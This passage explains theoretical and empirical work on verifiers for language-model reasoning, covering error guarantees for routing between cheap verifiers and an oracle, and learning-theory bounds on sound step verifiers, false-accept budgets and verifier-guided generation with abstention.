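Their main theorem makes no assumption about the tasks, the generator or the cheap verifiers, all of which may change at any time. With probability at least 1 − δ, each error rate stays below its target plus a slack term. If all N wrong answers go to one of K verifiers, the slack for false accepts is

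slack = (1/η + 2/q)/N + √(2 log(4K/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4K/δ)/(3Nq)

where η is the step size and q is the smallest probability of consulting the oracle. The slack shrinks as N grows, but slowly. With two verifiers, 90% confidence, η = 0.05 and q = 0.1, it is 24 percentage points after 2,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. In the first case, a target of 20% guarantees only that the false-accept rate is below 44%.

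The measured rates were much better than that. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and two small Qwen models served as verifiers, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 1.0 for the oracle. Easy and hard problems alternated in blocks. The table gives results for 400 MATH problems, with both targets set at 20%.

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | Answers sent to the oracle | Average cost per answer | Problems solved |
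|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B alone | 77% | 8% | 27% | 0.37 | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0.34 | 69.8% |
| Routing between both | 16% | 19% | 20% | 0.31 | 73.3% |

Routing also met both targets on logic puzzles, trivia questions and algebra, while each verifier alone exceeded the target for false accepts on every dataset. On MATH, the probability of using the cheaper verifier fell from 55% on easy problems to 19% on hard ones. Routing still met its targets when the difficulty changed with every problem.

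It is unclear how much of this came from routing, because Hajihashemi and Shen's system also combines each verifier's score with the share of other answers that agree with the one under review. On MATH, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so the agreement signal may account for much of the gains. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the gains to the combination and don't report results for routing without the agreement signal.

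The oracle for MATH and the trivia questions was GPT-4o acting as a judge, so mistakes it shares with the small models don't appear in the error rates. The guarantee doesn't cover these mistakes either, because it treats the oracle's verdict as the truth.

The targets are also averages over the whole stream, so many false accepts on a run of hard problems can be offset by few on easy ones. And because the targets apply to single answers, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer to a problem can be much higher than the false-accept rate. If all five answers to a problem are wrong and errors are independent, a false-accept rate of 20% gives a 67% chance of accepting at least one.

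### Learning a verifier that never accepts a wrong step

The methods so far adjust thresholds on existing verifiers. Balcan and colleagues use learning theory to study how many labelled examples it takes to find a good verifier. They start from a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. Each candidate takes a problem and the steps so far, and accepts or rejects the latest step. The learner must find a good candidate, or combine several, using solutions whose first faulty step is marked.

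If the learner may make both kinds of error, it can choose any candidate that agrees with all the examples. A candidate that errs on more than a share ε of solutions survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that

m = (1/ε) × (log |H| + log(1/δ))

examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 90% confidence, this is 323 examples. With a million million candidates it is only 599. But the promise covers only solutions from the same source as the examples, so it fails once the generator reacts to the verifier.

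A stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution, whatever its source. The same number of examples is still enough if each problem has only a few correct solutions, the learner sees them all, and the set of possible steps is finite. This is because the learner then knows that any departure from those solutions is wrong.

The number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| when problems have many correct solutions and each example shows just one. To prove this, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible solutions to a problem into |H| groups, exactly one of which is faulty. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group and accepts everything else, so a correct solution rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. After |H|/4 examples, at least three quarters of the groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct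 solutions must accept some from at least a third of those unseen groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty solutions.

Some sets of candidates avoid this problem. Suppose there are n possible axioms, and each of 2^n candidates allows a different subset of them. A learner can allow only the axioms that have appeared in correct solutions. It then never accepts a forbidden axiom, and it needs a number of examples proportional to n, not 2^n.

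### A budget for false accepts

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source. The learner judges any sequence of solutions, including one designed to mislead it, and is told after each verdict where the first faulty step was. The theory counts the learner's mistakes over the whole sequence.

A learner that is allowed both false accepts and false rejects can follow the majority vote of the candidate verifiers that have been right so far. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards it, which removes at least half of the remaining candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, because a 20th would leave no candidates and the perfect verifier is never discarded.

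A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each false reject may eliminate only one candidate, so a learner that starts with a million candidates could make 999,999 false rejects.

For a worst case, suppose exactly one of a million possible steps is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different step. A learner that is allowed no false accepts has to reject every new step, and can wrongly reject 999,999 steps before only the faulty one remains. If the learner is allowed one false accept, it can accept every new step until it accepts the faulty one. After that single mistake, it can identify the perfect verifier.

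Between these extremes, the learner has a budget of k false accepts and tries to minimize its total mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* gives an upper bound on this total for any set of candidates. For a million candidates, the bound is as follows.

| False accepts allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The exact number for a particular set of candidates is its soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that makes at most k false accepts. In each round, the adversary presents a step, the learner accepts or rejects it, and the adversary then labels the step correct or faulty so that the learner's decision is wrong. Each label must agree with at least one remaining candidate.

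Balcan and colleagues prove that an algorithm can match this number and that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes within the same budget. When the remaining candidates disagree about a step, their algorithm chooses the verdict that, if wrong, would leave the smaller dimension. Wrongly rejecting the step would leave the budget unchanged and rule out the candidates that rejected it. Wrongly accepting it would use one unit of budget and rule out the candidates that accepted it.

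A larger budget helps much more in some problems than in others. In some puzzles where the learner has to discover which moves are legal, it can avoid all false accepts without making more mistakes overall, by allowing only moves it has seen in correct solutions. At the other extreme, *Verify to Amplify* describes an infinite set of geometric verifiers for which the number of mistakes is unlimited if the budget is below a certain size, and small otherwise.

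Weighting each kind of mistake by its harm can replace the budget, much like the weighted losses used in training. In the example with one faulty step among n, accepting everything causes at most one false accept, and rejecting everything causes at most n − 1 false rejects. The lowest total harm that a learner can guarantee is the smaller of the harms from these two strategies. With a million steps, avoiding false accepts is therefore worthwhile only if one false accept does more harm than 999,999 false rejects.

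### Steering a weak generator

*Verify to Amplify* then uses such a verifier to build solutions one step at a time, choosing each step by rejection sampling. If no candidate passes after a set number of tries, the system answers "I don't know".

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator has a 50% chance of proposing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. Without a verifier, it could produce a fully correct solution as rarely as once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 14 tries per step, the system would succeed more than 99% of the time.

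A learned verifier makes mistakes, and the two kinds have different results. A false accept puts a wrong step into the solution, which may then reach the user. If the verifier falsely rejects every correct proposal, the system runs out of tries and abstains. Let M_fa and M_fr be the most false accepts and false rejects that the learner can make during training, and let ε be the total error the developer allows. With high probability, the trained system satisfies

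chance of a wrong solution ≤ ε × M_fa / (M_fa + M_fr)

chance of "I don't know" ≤ ε + δ + share of problems on which the generator is too weak

The first bound depends only on false accepts, so a learner that never makes one produces a system that never gives a wrong solution. False rejects contribute ε × M_fr/(M_fa + M_fr) to the second bound, and false accepts contribute the rest of ε, because accepting a wrong step can also lead to a dead end.

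For example, suppose 30 of 100 possible steps in one group are faulty, and 1 of 10,000 in another. A learner that rejects every unfamiliar step in the first group and accepts every unfamiliar step in the second makes at most 70 false rejects and one false accept. With ε = 7.1%, at most 0.1% of solutions are wrong, and false rejects add at most 7 percentage points to the abstention rate. The main training set needs about 8,000 problems.

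To rule out wrong solutions entirely, the learner would have to reject unfamiliar steps in both groups and could make 10,069 false rejects. It would then need more than a million training problems to keep the false rejects' contribution to abstentions at 7 points.

These results require the learner to train on the generator's responses to the learner's own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves well until the verifier rejects a correct step, and then often proposes a particular wrong one. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so recordings of its sessions don't show that wrong step. They prove that a learner trained only on such recordings must either reject correct steps at a substantial rate or give wrong solutions at a rate of at least about d/m, where m is the number of training sessions and d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. Training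 on the learner's own sessions lowers the rate of wrong solutions to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, and turns most of the remaining error into abstentions.

### What these proofs assume

Both works by Balcan and colleagues assume that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect, but a developer who trains a neural network has no reason to expect that any setting of its weights judges every step correctly. A network with a billion 16-bit weights also has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so even the logarithmic bound allows 16 billion mistakes. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, but the bounds don't explain why.

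The proofs also require labels without errors. The majority method discards every candidate that disagrees with a label, so one wrong label can eliminate the perfect verifier. The audits found faulty labels even in carefully screened data. The number of labels is also a difficulty, since in the ten-step example an expert might have to judge up to 140 proposed steps per problem, or more than a million over 8,000 problems. When each problem has only a few correct solutions and all of them are known, a program can label each step by checking whether it continues one of them.

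The guarantee for steering also requires the generator to have some minimum chance of finding an acceptable next step from every correct partial solution it reaches. Ordinary reasoning can violate this condition when a valid step doesn't lead towards a solution, so the labels have to reflect progress as well as correctness. Problems that don't meet the condition count towards abstentions, and they could make up most of a hard benchmark.

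Finally, the optimal algorithm must compute the dimension of the remaining candidates at each disputed step, which is feasible for small, structured sets but not for neural networks. These mistake bounds therefore don't apply to verifiers trained by gradient descent, though developers can still calibrate the finished verifier on held-out outputs.
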